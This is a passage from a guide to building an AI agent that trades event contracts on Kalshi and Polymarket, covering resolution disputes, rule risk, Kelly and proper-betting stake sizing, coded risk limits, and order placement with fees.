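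Up-or-down markets instead compare two readings of an average price from Chainlink, a data provider, so there is nothing to vote on. The UMA procedure is also changing. OpenZeppelin, a security firm that audited the code linking UMA to Polymarket's newer contracts, describes a version that keeps proposals and disputes but adds administrative controls. An agent should therefore look up the procedure for each market.

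Kalshi decides outcomes itself. According to Kota, an operations team checks each event against sources named in advance, such as government statistics or league results, and an Outcome Review Committee handles ambiguous cases. This is quick and makes one regulated company accountable for the decision, but traders depend on that company's judgement, and an agent has no public vote or debate to follow while it waits.

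### Three disputes

**Zelensky's suit (2025).** Polymarket asked whether the Ukrainian president would wear a suit in public between 22 May and 30 June 2025. He then attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes the dispute that followed. Some traders called the outfit a suit, while others objected that it had no tie and was not a matching set. Traders proposed and disputed both outcomes. The market had more than $200 million in trading volume when UMA's voters decided on NO. Losing traders complained that power was centralised and the interpretation subjective, and UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur denied that anyone had manipulated the vote.

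An agent that used the usual definition of a suit, a jacket and trousers made to match, would probably have bought NO and won, but one that searched for people calling the outfit a suit would have found plenty and could easily have bought YES. Better forecasting would not have helped, because everyone could already see what Zelensky was wearing.

Traders bet on whether Strategy, a company that holds a large amount of bitcoin, would sell any by 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time on 31 May 2026. Blockport's *Polymarket $150M Bitcoin-sale dispute goes to UMA token vote* puts the market at about $150 million and reports that its rules named the company's public disclosures and blockchain data as the main sources. On 1 June, Strategy disclosed in a regulatory filing that it had sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May.

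An agent would probably have read the filing as proof of YES, because the sale took place before the deadline and the filing came from a source named in the rules. According to Crypto Valley Journal, Polymarket argued in an official bulletin that no statement, blockchain data or credible reporting had confirmed the sale within the market's time frame. The market resolved to NO, so an agent that bought YES would have lost. Two holders of YES sued Polymarket and its chief executive in New York on 3 July, according to The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision*.

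An agent that saw YES trading at a low price after the filing would have mistaken it for a sure profit unless it had read the bulletin. An agent that bought YES in mid-May had no such warning. It could only have seen that the rules didn't settle whether a late disclosure would count.

**The Iran peace deal (June 2026).** The contract with a 15 June deadline used the rules in the table above. On Sunday 14 June, Donald Trump wrote that the deal with Iran was "now complete", and Iran's Supreme National Security Council later confirmed that the two countries had finalised a memorandum, according to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026). The memorandum declared an immediate and permanent end to military operations and committed both sides to reach a final agreement within 60 days. The formal signing took place on 17 June, two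 days after the deadline.

Trading volume in Polymarket's Iran peace market was $345 million across all the deadlines as of 15 June, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Polymarket Traders Clash Over $345 Million Iran Peace Market* (2026). It later reached $478.91 million, including $177.37 million on the 15 June contract, according to CTech's *Was the Iran deal real?*. UMA's voters decided on YES, so holders of NO received nothing.

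A careful agent would probably have bought NO. The memorandum looked temporary, nobody had formally signed it, and the rules excluded temporary agreements and statements of progress. But supporters of YES pointed out that the rules also allowed public confirmation by both governments instead of a signature, and that the memorandum contained the word "permanent".

One trader who lost 100,000 shekels told reporters he watched the price swing towards YES but kept his NO contracts because he was sure Polymarket would not let the market close that way. By then the price was evidence about how the voters would read the rules, and an agent that treats its own interpretation as certain would make the same mistake of ignoring it.

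The losing traders blame concentrated voting power. One of them calculated that seven of the 565 participants controlled 50.3% of the votes, and that at least three wallets had both bet on YES and voted for it. Those conflicts of interest are a weakness of the system, but the seven holders may not have changed this result. While the vote was still open, The Block reported that more than 99% of the voting power had gone to YES. If the final count was similar, YES would have won without them.

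No single way of reading the rules would have given the right answer in all three disputes. Requiring clear proof before the deadline worked for the suit and the bitcoin sale but probably not for Iran. An agent that learned from the Strategy vote to be strict about timing would have bought NO on Iran two weeks later and lost.

### Whether a model can predict disputes and their outcomes

Wen and colleagues tested both abilities. In October 2025 they collected 140,582 Polymarket markets and found 558 that traders had disputed, with a combined trading volume of $972 million. Sports made up 31.5% of the disputed markets, politics 20.4% and crypto 16.7%. The study does not give dispute rates by subject, so the large share for sports may just reflect how many sports markets Polymarket runs.

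The first test used the 259 disputed markets that had reached a final outcome. Five models received the rules and searched the web for information from before UMA's decision. Each model answered three times, and its majority answer counted.

| Model | Agreement with UMA's decision | Same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.58% | 87.64% |
| Qwen Max | 89.19% | 96.14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.03% | 95.75% |
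| GPT-4o | 78.38% | 64.09% |
| GPT-4o with built-in search | 71.43% | 86.10% |

The best model disagreed with UMA in 27 of the 259 markets. Qwen Max gave very stable answers but was wrong about as often as DeepSeek, so asking one model the same question three times is a poor check on its interpretation.

These results don't show that an agent could profit from disputes. The models could search for anything published before the decision, which may have included the traders' arguments, the market price and early vote counts. In the Iran case, a search during the vote would have found the 99% figure. Wen and colleagues don't compare the models with the market price. If the eventual winner was already trading at $0.95, a model that was right 90% of the time would lose money by following its own answers. They also don't report how often a simple rule such as "always answer NO" would have matched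 UMA.

In the second test, the models had to predict which markets would later be disputed. They saw only the rule text, timestamps and twelve examples, nine of them disputed. The test set paired 549 disputed markets with 549 randomly chosen undisputed ones, so random guessing would be right half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate, at 57%, followed by DeepSeek V3.1 at 54%, Qwen Max at 47% and GPT-4o at 40%.

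Even Claude's 57% would be of little use in practice. Claude flagged about 34% of the disputed markets and 20% of the undisputed ones, but only about 0.4% of all the markets in the data had a dispute. If Claude screened all of them at those rates, fewer than one in a hundred of its warnings would be correct, and it would miss about two thirds of the disputes.

Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes come mainly from events in the world, such as conflicting reports or late confirmation, and that clear wording does little to prevent them. Their experiment does not establish the claim about wording, because the text may contain warning signs that these four models failed to recognise. The three disputes do fit the claim about events. For example, "Sell any bitcoin by May 31" looks clear, but becomes ambiguous if a company sells in the last days of May and reports it on 1 June. A human who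 read that rule in early May would probably have missed the problem too, although the study did not test human readers.

An agent can therefore interpret rules fairly well once the facts are known, but it can't predict from the wording alone where problems will arise. Before the trade, it is better to have the model list specific ways the event could happen and check each one against the rules. For the Strategy contract, it would have been easy to list the scenario in which the company sells in time but discloses the sale late.

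### What AI oracles reveal about reading errors

Some developers want language models to serve as oracles, which declare the outcomes of markets. Their experiments are useful to traders because an AI oracle and a trading agent have to read the same rules. Kota gave three models, including DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, the same search results for 1,189 settled Kalshi questions. The results included up to ten sources per question, published no later than a day after the market resolved.

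The best single model was right 82.42% of the time. Weighting the models' votes by their confidence raised this to 83.43%. If the models' errors had been independent, a simple majority vote would have reached about 91%, but they tended to fail on the same questions. Accuracy ranged from 93% on sports questions to 58% on questions about companies, with crypto at 66%.

Agreement between the models was still a useful signal:

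| The three models' answers | Questions | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous, above-median confidence | 563 | 97.87% |
| Unanimous, lower confidence | 415 | 75.42% |
| Split two to one | 211 | 57.82% |

A split vote was right only slightly more often than a coin toss, so a trading agent should stop when there is disagreement about the rules. Kota recommends automatically settling only the questions with unanimous, confident answers, which make up 47% of the total, and sending the rest to humans.

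Kota also had the models read each other's reasoning and answer again, and accuracy was only 76.11%. He attributes the drop to confident models talking others out of correct answers, but his own figures make that doubtful. Only 88 answers changed during the debate, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better, and a net loss of two answers is far too small to explain a gap of about seven points. The debating models were already less accurate before they saw each other's answers. When they agreed in the first round, they were right 80% of the time, compared with 88% for unanimous answers in the voting system. Different instructions to the models may explain much of the gap. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against debate, but it also gives no reason to pay for a debate.

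All three models wrongly answered NO to two questions because their sources lacked explicit confirmation. One was whether the S&P 500 would rise above 6,699.99 before 2026. It did, but the search had returned only forecasts from 2023 and 2024. The other was whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. The sources implied cuts of about $825 billion, but none confirmed that the bill had become law.

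In both cases the models treated missing evidence as evidence that the event had not happened. A trading agent that does this might sell a winning YES contract because its search missed the announcement. Its instructions should allow a third answer, "cannot tell yet". UMA's experimental bot has a similar option, "Too Early", for when the evidence is insufficient.

### What rule risk does to the price

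Suppose the agent in the running example has corrected its forecast to 0.66 and YES still costs $0.60. It then reads the rules and estimates that if the event happens, there is a 10% chance it will not count, for instance because confirmation comes too late. The chance that YES pays is therefore 0.66 × 0.90 = 0.594, which is below the price even before fees.

| Chance that the event happens but doesn't count | Chance that YES pays | Expected profit on 100 contracts after Kalshi's fee |
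|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.660 | $4.32 |
| 5% | 0.627 | $1.02 |
| 10% | 0.594 | −$2.28 |
| 20% | 0.528 | −$8.88 |

The trade breaks even if there is about a 6.5% chance that the event, should it happen, won't count under the rules. The agent can't estimate such a small probability precisely, so a six-cent edge is safe only when the rules leave almost no doubt about what counts.

The error can also go the other way, because a market may pay YES when the event, as most people understand it, has not happened. The full calculation is:

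chance that YES pays = p × (1 − m) + (1 − p) × f

Here p is the probability of the event, m is the chance that the event doesn't count if it happens, and f is the chance that the market pays YES if the event doesn't happen. With p at 0.66, m at 10% and f at 5%, the probability that YES pays is 0.594 + 0.017 = 0.611. That is above the price but below the 0.617 needed to break even after the fee. Buying NO isn't profitable either, because it costs $0.43 plus a fee and pays only 39% of the time.

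Before subtracting anything, the agent should check whether its forecast already includes this risk. If it scored its past forecasts against what the contracts paid, the correction from 0.70 to 0.66 already includes an average amount of rule risk, and the extra discount should cover only what is unusual about this contract. If it scored them against whether the events happened in the ordinary sense, the full discount applies.

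Rule risk may also explain why the contract looked cheap. If other traders agree that the event has a 66% chance but have noticed the problem with the rules, $0.60 may be a fair price, and the agent only appears to have an edge because it missed the problem. Because the agent trades only where it disagrees with the price, it will pick such contracts unusually often. Forecasting benchmarks can miss this danger. Gu and colleagues, for example, excluded markets with unclear rules from their test.

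### A checklist before the order

1. Download the full rules and every clarification, and save a copy with the forecast. A summary from a third-party site is not enough.
2. Write one sentence that states what must happen, by what time in which time zone, and which source must show it. Forecast that sentence instead of the title.
3. Check whether the deadline applies to the event, to its confirmation or to both.
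4. List several ways the event could happen without counting, and several ways the market could pay YES without it. Estimate m and f from the list.
5. Give the rules and the list to at least two different models, without showing either the other's answer, and compare their readings.
6. Identify who declares the outcome and how long a dispute could tie up the money.
7. Look for new clarifications and pending proposals immediately before sending the order.
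8. Recalculate the expected profit with the rule risk included.

Code can enforce the first and seventh steps by refusing any order that has no saved rules or no recent check for clarifications. The fourth step depends on judgement, so a human who knows the subject can help most there.

The agent should not trade when:

- it can't retrieve the complete rules;
- the outcome depends on a word that the rules don't define and informed people use differently;
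- the event could easily happen before the deadline and become public after it, and the rules don't cover that case;
- the models' readings disagree and nothing in the text settles the matter;
- somebody has already disputed the outcome, unless the agent has a tested record of predicting such votes;
- a plausible amount of rule risk would eliminate the expected profit.

If a dispute begins after the agent has bought a contract, the agent should decide whether to keep it. It should estimate the probability that the voters or the exchange will rule in its favor and compare that with what it would get by selling. If it estimates a 0.50 probability of a YES ruling and can sell its YES contract for $0.57, it should sell, even if it is still convinced that its own reading of the rules is correct.

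## Choosing the stake, and why accurate forecasts can still lose money

Once the agent has corrected its forecast and read the rules, it has to decide how much of the $10,000 to stake on the contract. This choice can matter as much as the forecast because gains and losses compound. An account that falls by half has to double to recover, so an agent that stakes too much can pick the right side most of the time and still lose money.

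### The Kelly stake

The usual starting point is a formula that John Kelly of Bell Labs published in 1956. It gives the share of an account that makes the account grow fastest over many bets, provided the probability is exactly right. Suppose the agent spends a share f of its account on YES at price q. If YES pays, the account grows by a factor of 1 + f(1 − q)/q. If it doesn't, only 1 − f of the account is left. Successive results multiply, so the quantity to maximise is the average logarithm of these factors:

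growth per bet = p × ln(1 + f(1 − q)/q) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f)

Here p is the probability that YES pays. The derivative with respect to f is zero at

Kelly stake = (p − q)/(1 − q)

With a forecast of 0.70 and a price of $0.60, the stake is 0.10/0.40, or 25% of the account. The agent would spend $2,500 on about 4,167 contracts and have $11,667 if it wins the bet or $7,500 if it loses.

The formula assumes p is correct. Suppose the true chance is 0.62. Buying YES at $0.60 still gains two cents per contract on average before fees, but the 25% stake shrinks the account by about 1.4% per bet in log terms. The table shows growth per bet, before fees, for three stakes.

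| Stake | True chance 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (full Kelly for 0.70) | +2.2% | +0.4% | −1.4% | −2.3% |
| 12.5% (half) | +1.6% | +0.7% | −0.1% | −0.5% |
| 6.25% (a quarter) | +0.9% | +0.5% | +0.1% | −0.1% |

If 62 out of 100 such bets win, an agent that starts with $10,000 and stakes 25% of its balance each time ends with about $2,530. An agent that stakes 6.25% ends with about $10,800, although Kalshi's taker fee would turn that gain into a loss of roughly 9%.

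*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a test in which language models bet through a season of English football, gives an identity that explains the loss. At the full Kelly stake, the account's average log growth equals the forecast's log score minus the market's. The log score is the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. A full Kelly account therefore grows only if the forecast is more accurate than the price on this score. When the true chance is 0.62, a forecast of 0.70 is further off than a price of 0.60. The account grows at the 25% stake only if the true chance is above 0.651, whereas buying a small, fixed number of contracts requires a true chance above only 0.60.

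### Staking less than Kelly

Many traders stake half or a quarter of the Kelly amount. *The Axiomatic Trader* (2026) points out that this is the same as staking full Kelly on a forecast that has moved part of the way back to the price. In the running example, a weight of 60% corrects the forecast from 0.70 to 0.66, which also lowers the Kelly stake to 60% of its original size, from 25% to 15%. An agent that has corrected its forecast has therefore already reduced its stake in this way.

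There are still reasons to stake less. The weight is uncertain, even after several hundred settled forecasts. Full Kelly also produces large losses along the way, even when every probability is right. In the standard approximation for many small bets, a full Kelly account has an even chance of falling to half its starting value at some point. At a quarter of Kelly, the chance is below 1%.

The next table shows how much the stake depends on these corrections. The price q includes Kalshi's fee and is 0.6168.

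| Probability the agent uses | Kelly stake from $10,000 | A quarter of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70, the raw forecast | $2,171 | $543 |
| 0.66, corrected with a weight of 60% | $1,127 | $282 |
| 0.633, corrected with a weight of 33% | $423 | $106 |
| 0.627, weight of 60% and a 5% rule risk | $266 | $67 |

The stake on the same contract at the same price can thus be $2,171 or $67. A quarter of the Kelly stake on the raw forecast is still $543, more than the full Kelly stake on either of the two most cautious estimates.

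### Positions that win or lose together

The formula assumes one bet at a time. Suppose the agent finds four contracts at $0.60, each with a true chance of 0.66, and stakes the Kelly amount of 15% of its account on each. If the events are independent, the account grows by about 3.0% per round before fees, and the chance of losing all four bets is 1.3%. If all four depend on the same election result, and so all win or all lose together, the agent has in effect placed one bet of 60% of its account. It then has a 34% chance of losing that 60%, and the account shrinks by about 8.9% per round in log terms, even though every forecast is exactly right.

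When contracts move together perfectly, the agent should split one Kelly stake between them, which here means 3.75% each. Most contracts are only partly correlated. Calculating the exact stakes then requires a probability for every combination of outcomes, and twenty yes-or-no contracts have more than a million combinations. *Efficient Multivariate Kelly Optimization Reveals Sigmoidal Scaling Laws* (2026) looks for approximations where the exact calculation is not feasible. Capping the total stake per event is cruder, but it doesn't require estimating the correlations.

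Some bets are linked in ways that are hard to see from the contract titles. If a model consistently underestimates AI progress, its bets on a benchmark, a product launch and a mathematics prize will tend to lose together.

An agent can also bet on the same contract repeatedly without taking account of what it already holds. Suppose it stakes 15%, and on its next pass through the loop it sees the same price and the same forecast. If it applies the formula to its remaining cash, it buys again. After five passes, 56% of the account is in one contract. *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (2026) gives a version of the formula that includes existing positions:

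stake as a share of cash = p − ((1 − p)/o) × (1 + w/b)

Here o is the profit per dollar staked if the bet wins, b is the cash left, and w is the amount the existing position pays if the event happens. After the initial purchase, the agent has $8,500 in cash and 2,500 contracts, and o is 0.40/0.60. The formula gives a stake of zero, which is correct.

### How profit depends on accuracy and disagreement

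Gu and colleagues studied how forecasts turn into profit when the agent divides a fixed budget between bets and does not compound its winnings. They split the expected profit into three parts:

expected profit = score gap + divergence − liquidity loss

The score gap is how much more accurate the forecast is than the market price. Divergence measures how far the forecast is from the price and is never negative. Liquidity loss is the extra cost when the agent's own order pushes the price against it. The equation holds for a staking method called proper betting. Under the Brier score, this means buying a number of contracts proportional to the gap between forecast and price.

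For 100 YES contracts in the running example, with no fees and no liquidity loss, the split works out as follows.

| True chance | Score gap | Divergence | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | +$5 | +$5 | +$10 |
| 0.65 | $0 | +$5 | +$5 |
| 0.62 | −$3 | +$5 | +$2 |
| 0.60 | −$5 | +$5 | $0 |
| 0.55 | −$10 | +$5 | −$5 |

If the true chance is 0.62, the forecast of 0.70 is less accurate than the price, but the trade still makes money on average because the agent buys the side that the market underprices. Betting the full Kelly stake on the same forecast shrinks the account over repeated trades. A backtest with small fixed stakes can therefore look profitable while a live account with compounding Kelly stakes loses money on identical forecasts.

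A forecaster can also be more accurate than the market and still lose money. Gu and colleagues construct an event with three possible outcomes, which the market prices at 80%, 10% and 10%. The forecaster assigns them 64%, 32% and 4%, and the true chances are 10%, 10% and 80%. The market and the forecaster are both badly wrong, but the forecaster's Brier score is slightly better. Under Kelly betting, the forecaster divides the whole account between the outcomes according to its own probabilities and loses 28% of it on average. Proper betting on the same forecast has a positive expected profit.

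They attribute the loss to Kelly's assumption that the forecast probabilities are true. The identity from *KellyBench* gives a more specific reason. The forecaster put only 4% on the most likely outcome, compared with the market's 10%, and the log score penalizes this so heavily that the forecaster scores worse than the market. An agent that sizes its bets by Kelly should therefore use the log score to compare its forecasts with the market price, since a better Brier score doesn't guarantee growth.

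Gu and colleagues also prove that proper betting is essentially the only method that guarantees an expected profit whenever the forecast is more accurate than the price. This matters for events with three or more outcomes, but adds little for a single yes-or-no contract, where any stake on the right side has a positive expected profit before costs. The theorem covers only average profit, so an agent can follow a method that is profitable on average and still run out of money.

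### Results on past forecasts

The newest models were only slightly more accurate than the market price, but with proper betting they earned large simulated returns. The table gives each figure as a percentage of the money staked.

| Model | Score gap | Divergence | Return (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +11.7 | +27.2 | +38.9 (27.4 to 50.9) |
| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | +16.7 | +29.0 (16.7 to 42.7) |
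| GPT-5.6 Sol | +10.9 | +15.9 | +26.7 (14.4 to 41.4) |
| GPT-5.5, prompt B | −15.4 | +32.2 | +16.8 (2.3 to 33.3) |
| GPT-5.5, prompt C | −15.6 | +22.9 | +7.3 (−3.3 to 17.3) |
| GPT-5.4 | −65.0 | +64.8 | −0.2 (−7.8 to 7.3) |

GPT-5.5 was less accurate than the market price with both prompts, but with one of them it still earned a return clearly above zero. For the three leading models, staking the same amount on every disagreement with the price returned 22 to 30 percentage points less than proper betting, which would leave returns of only about 2% to 9%. These results come from simulations in which the agent's orders never move the price, so they overstate what a large account could earn.

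The Kelly accounts did far worse. Seventeen of the 18 combinations of model and prompt lost their entire balance, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5. The exception was GPT-5.6 Sol, whose account grew more than thirteenfold, but the interval is so wide that this figure is almost meaningless.

This is weaker evidence against Kelly than it appears, because the formula printed in the paper is wrong for NO bets. It divides the gap between the forecast and the YES price, q, by 1 − q for both YES and NO bets, but a NO bet should divide by q. With a YES price of $0.90 and a forecast of 0.80, the correct stake on NO is 0.10/0.90, or 11% of the account, but the printed formula gives 100%. With a forecast of 0.70 it gives 200%, and the simulation allowed borrowing to cover such stakes. Correct Kelly stakes on yes-or-no contracts never require borrowing. If the code matches the formula, some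 of these accounts went to zero because the stake was miscalculated. An agent's developer could make the same mistake, and it would affect only NO trades.

Whether an agent should bet more when its forecast is further from the market price depends on the model. Seven older models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, won over 50% of their bets when the gap was small but less than 30% when it was 50 points. At gaps of 70 to 90 points, they won 7% of their bets and lost 57% of the money staked. Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.6 had roughly flat win rates and returned 14.2% and 17.5%, although they were almost exactly as accurate as the market.

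Gu and colleagues tested the effect of these patterns with artificial forecasters. When the forecaster was more accurate than the market, staking in proportion to the gap returned 38% to 49%. When it was less accurate by the same amount, the same rule lost 30% to 77%, and a gentler rule based on the log score lost less in every case. The best rule therefore depends on whether the agent is more accurate than the market, and it usually takes hundreds of settled forecasts to find out.

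### A month on Kalshi with $200

Gu and colleagues then had Gemini 3 Pro trade with real money on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026, starting with $200. Every two hours it updated its forecasts and adjusted its positions, but it traded again in a market only if the price had moved at least ten cents since its last trade there.

| Result | Value |
|---|---|
| Final balance | $360.67 (+80.3%) |
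| Return without the three best and three worst trades | +24.2% |
| Forecasts issued | 1,605 |
| Orders placed, and filled | 396, and 236 |
| Winning trades | 50.9% |
| Exchange fees | $26.31 |
| Largest fall from a peak | $31.47 |
| Sharpe ratio (90% interval) | 3.35 (0.90 to 6.12) |

The Sharpe ratio is the average return divided by its volatility, here on a yearly scale. A value of 3.35 would be excellent for a fund, but the interval starts at 0.90, so the result is also consistent with a much more ordinary strategy. The drop from 80.3% to 24.2% shows that a handful of trades made most of the money.

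One good trade came from a careful reading of the rules. The contract was on whether the US president would sign any executive orders between 19 and 25 April. YES was trading at $0.66, but the agent noticed that the order in the news dated from 18 April. It lowered its forecast to 0.31, bought NO and made $19.23 on the market. In another trade, it worked out that a weekly report on the US oil reserve would not yet reflect an announced release. It made $45.65 on that market, but the trade took place in late March, before the stated test period. If the total profit includes that trade, the market supplied 28% of it.

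The agent traded only in selected markets. It avoided contracts on whether somebody would say a particular word, because models had done badly on them. It also avoided markets that closed in less than two days or more than fourteen, and it stopped trading three hours before an event resolved. Gu and colleagues dropped a contract on the month's "top AI model" because its rules did not specify which ranking to use, and they do not say whether the agent had already traded it. These exclusions are sensible, but a user who lets an agent trade in every market should not expect the same result.

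The small account also limits what the test can show. Even with orders of a few dollars, 40% went unfilled, and a $10,000 account would need orders fifty times as large. Gu and colleagues say they wanted to see whether the method survives real spreads and fees, and that the test cannot establish a reliable edge. Kalshi, where their co-author Kagan works, earns fees when people trade. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), a benchmark of agents that trade stocks, found that even a year of a single run was not enough to distinguish most models, so by that standard 26 days of trading is very weak evidence of skill.

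### One set of forecasts, five ways to stake

In *Beyond Forecasting*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed archived decisions from Raven-Agent, their own system for Polymarket, with five policies. They used the same forecasts each time and changed only the trading rules.

| Policy | Trades | Brier score | Return on money staked (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 on every forecast with a positive edge | 58 | 0.329 | −10.7% (−24.7 to 3.2) |
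| Stakes in proportion to edge | 58 | 0.329 | −55.5% (−71.8 to −29.2) |
| $10 where the edge exceeds five points | 48 | 0.302 | −9.3% (−25.1 to 6.8) |
| $10 after Raven-Agent's filters | 42 | 0.258 | −4.7% (−20.6 to 11.5) |
| Quarter-Kelly stakes after the same filters | 42 | 0.258 | +15.9% (3.8 to 30.0) |

The filters removed forecasts with old market data, low confidence, thin trading or too much money already on the same event. Wang and colleagues conclude that trade selection, stake sizing and risk controls materially improve results even with the same forecaster.

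The loss of 55.5% is the most convincing result. The forecasts' Brier score of 0.329 is worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, and the largest claimed edges were often the largest errors. Staking in proportion to edge put the most money on those errors. The same kind of rule produced good returns for the strongest models in the study by Gu and colleagues, so whether it makes or loses money depends on how good the forecasts are.

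The gain of 15.9% is much harder to believe. Even after filtering, the forecasts scored 0.258, slightly worse than forecasting 50% every time, and betting equal stakes on them lost money. The whole profit therefore comes from larger stakes on the trades that happened to win. With only 42 trades, some of them on related events, luck could easily explain that. The intervals are too narrow because they treat the trades as independent. The calculation also values unsettled contracts at market prices.

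The gap between −55.5% and +15.9% also reflects two changes, the filters and the sizing rule. Wang and colleagues did not run quarter-Kelly stakes on all 58 forecasts, or stakes in proportion to edge on the filtered 42, so the table doesn't show how much of the gap comes from each change. They extended the replay to 132 trades with equal stakes, and the return was 5.9%, with an interval from −4.5% to 16.1%. That set contained only trades the system had chosen, so it can't be used to test the filters either.

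One archived trade shows why staking a quarter of the Kelly amount is not a sufficient safeguard. In March 2026 the agent considered a contract on whether crude oil would reach $100 by the end of the month. NO cost $0.346, and the agent estimated an 82% chance that NO would win. Full Kelly was 72.5% of the account, so the agent's quarter-Kelly proposal put 18.1%, or $1,812 out of $10,000, on a single contract. The agent's record listed a projected monthly return of 950.5%. The forecast should have been checked again because it differed by 47 points from the price in a busy market. Even if the agent's forecast had been given one-third of the weight and the market price two-thirds, a quarter of Kelly would have been about 6% of the account.

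### Rewarding the wrong thing in training

Training a model for accuracy can make its trades less profitable. Jang, Kim and Zhang (2025), in *The Losing Winner*, trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to classify the next day's Bitcoin market as rising, falling or flat. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. It became much more accurate than the untrained version but earned a lower return in simulated trading. Wang and colleagues report a return of −14.8% for the most accurate agent.

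*The Losing Winner* attributes the loss to a reward that ignored risk and the size of price moves. A model trained this way can be right on many quiet days and then lose more on one volatile day than it gained on all of them. The experiment used a small model and Bitcoin instead of event contracts, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over to prediction markets, but the mechanism does. If a developer rewards an agent for picking the winning side, the agent can be right 94% of the time by buying favourites at $0.95 and still lose an average of a cent per contract before fees. Training on profit after costs avoids that error, but profit is a noisy signal, so training needs many more trades.

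### Limits that belong in code

Models often produce a correct method for choosing the stake and then don't use it. In *KellyBench*, nearly every model discussed Kelly in its reasoning, but in seven of 25 runs the model wrote code for Kelly stakes and never used it when betting. Six runs ended with no money. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for betting a quarter of the Kelly stake, failed to call it, and then accidentally put 98% of its remaining money on one football match. These models date from early 2026 and newer ones are probably more reliable, but one such accident can empty an account.

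Asking a model to think about risk may not help either. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) examined 6,400 positions that agents took in crypto contracts with borrowed money, mostly in simulated accounts at live prices. The median agent borrowed as heavily in the most volatile markets as in the calmest. Agents that stated how far the price could move before they lost the position chose the same size as agents that didn't, and they lost it more often, in 5.8% of cases compared with 1.2%. Barton and colleagues conclude that the limit has to be enforced when the order is sent. Event contracts involve no borrowing, but the same reasoning applies to a cap that exists only in a prompt. Wang and colleagues report that in Prediction Arena, a live test with real money, a coded cap of 15% per market held, while the models often ignored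 written risk guidance.

Four hard limits address most of the failures above. The amounts are one cautious choice for a $10,000 account, and no study has shown that they are the best.

| Limit | Setting | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Per trade | $200 | A bad forecast, a wrong formula or an accidental order |
| Per event | $500 | Several contracts that depend on one result, or repeated purchases of the same contract |
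| Total at risk | $3,000 | Errors that the model makes across many subjects |
| Loss halt | No new positions once the account is 15% below its peak | Slow losses, including fees from constant trading |

The per-trade cap would have cut the crude oil proposal from $1,812 to $200. It would also reduce the $282 stake in the running example, giving up some growth if the forecast is good. The event cap has to count every related contract, including those on other exchanges, so someone has to decide in advance which contracts are related. All the caps should include unfilled orders, because several can fill at once. The code should take balances and positions from the exchange, since the model's notes may be out of date.

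Only the loss halt catches an agent that keeps buying and selling in small amounts. The loss should be calculated with open positions valued at the bid, which is what the account could get for them. Bad luck can also trigger a halt. In the same approximation as before, an agent that stakes a quarter of Kelly on correct probabilities has about a one-in-three chance of falling 15% below its starting balance at some point. A human should therefore read the log before restarting the agent, and the agent must not be able to restart itself.

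Raven-Agent also closes any position that has lost a fixed fraction of its cost. This makes less sense for event contracts, where the buyer can't lose more than the stake, which the cap already limits. A contract bought at $0.60 with a bid of $0.57 shows a 5% loss as soon as the order fills, so a tight loss limit would trigger a sale because of the spread alone.

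## Placing the order in a thin market

Once the agent has chosen a stake, it has to find sellers at a price that still leaves a profit. The offer at $0.60 may cover only a few hundred contracts, and every contract beyond those costs more. In a thin market, even a modest order buys everything offered at several prices.

### One order at four prices

Suppose the agent's corrected forecast is 0.66 and it wants 2,000 YES contracts. The order book contains these offers:

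| Price | Contracts on offer | Cost | Expected profit before fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.60 | 300 | $180 | +$18 |
| $0.62 | 500 | $310 | +$20 |
| $0.65 | 700 | $455 | +$7 |
| $0.70 | 500 | $350 | −$20 |

Buying all 2,000 contracts costs $1,295, or $0.6475 each. The agent saw a price of $0.60, so its slippage is 4.75 cents per contract, and its expected profit is $25. If it pays no more than $0.65 per contract, it buys 1,500 contracts and its expected profit rises to $45.

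A program that compares only the average price with the forecast would approve the larger order, because $0.6475 is below 0.66. But the last 500 contracts together have an expected loss of $20. The agent therefore has to compare its forecast with the price of the last contract it buys.

A small stake avoids most of this problem. Before fees, a quarter of the Kelly stake is $375, which buys about 614 contracts at an average of $0.61. Slippage is then about one cent per contract.

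### How fees change the best limit

On both exchanges, a taker pays a fee of rate × price × (1 − price) per contract, which is highest near $0.50. Kalshi's rate is 7%. Polymarket's rate is 1% or 5% in most markets, and finance, technology and very short Bitcoin markets are charged 5%. The next table gives the expected profit on the order above for different maximum prices.

| Maximum price | Contracts bought | No fee | Kalshi | Polymarket, 5% | Polymarket, 1% |
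|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.60 | 300 | $18.00 | $12.96 | $14.40 | $17.28 |
| $0.62 | 800 | $38.00 | $24.71 | $28.51 | $36.10 |
| $0.65 | 1,500 | $45.00 | $20.57 | $27.55 | $41.51 |
| $0.70 | 2,000 | $25.00 | −$6.78 | $2.30 | $20.46 |

Kalshi's fees lower the best maximum price from $0.65 to $0.62, because the 700 contracts at $0.65 have an expected profit of $7 before fees and incur $11.15 in fees. The full order has an expected profit before fees but an expected loss after them.

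Kalshi's fees per contract are lower near $0 or $1 and higher between 30 and 70 cents (InGame, 2026), but as a share of the purchase price they are highest on cheap contracts. A taker's fee is 6.3% of the purchase price at $0.10, 2.8% at $0.60 and 0.35% at $0.95. An agent that buys long shots therefore needs a larger edge relative to its stake.

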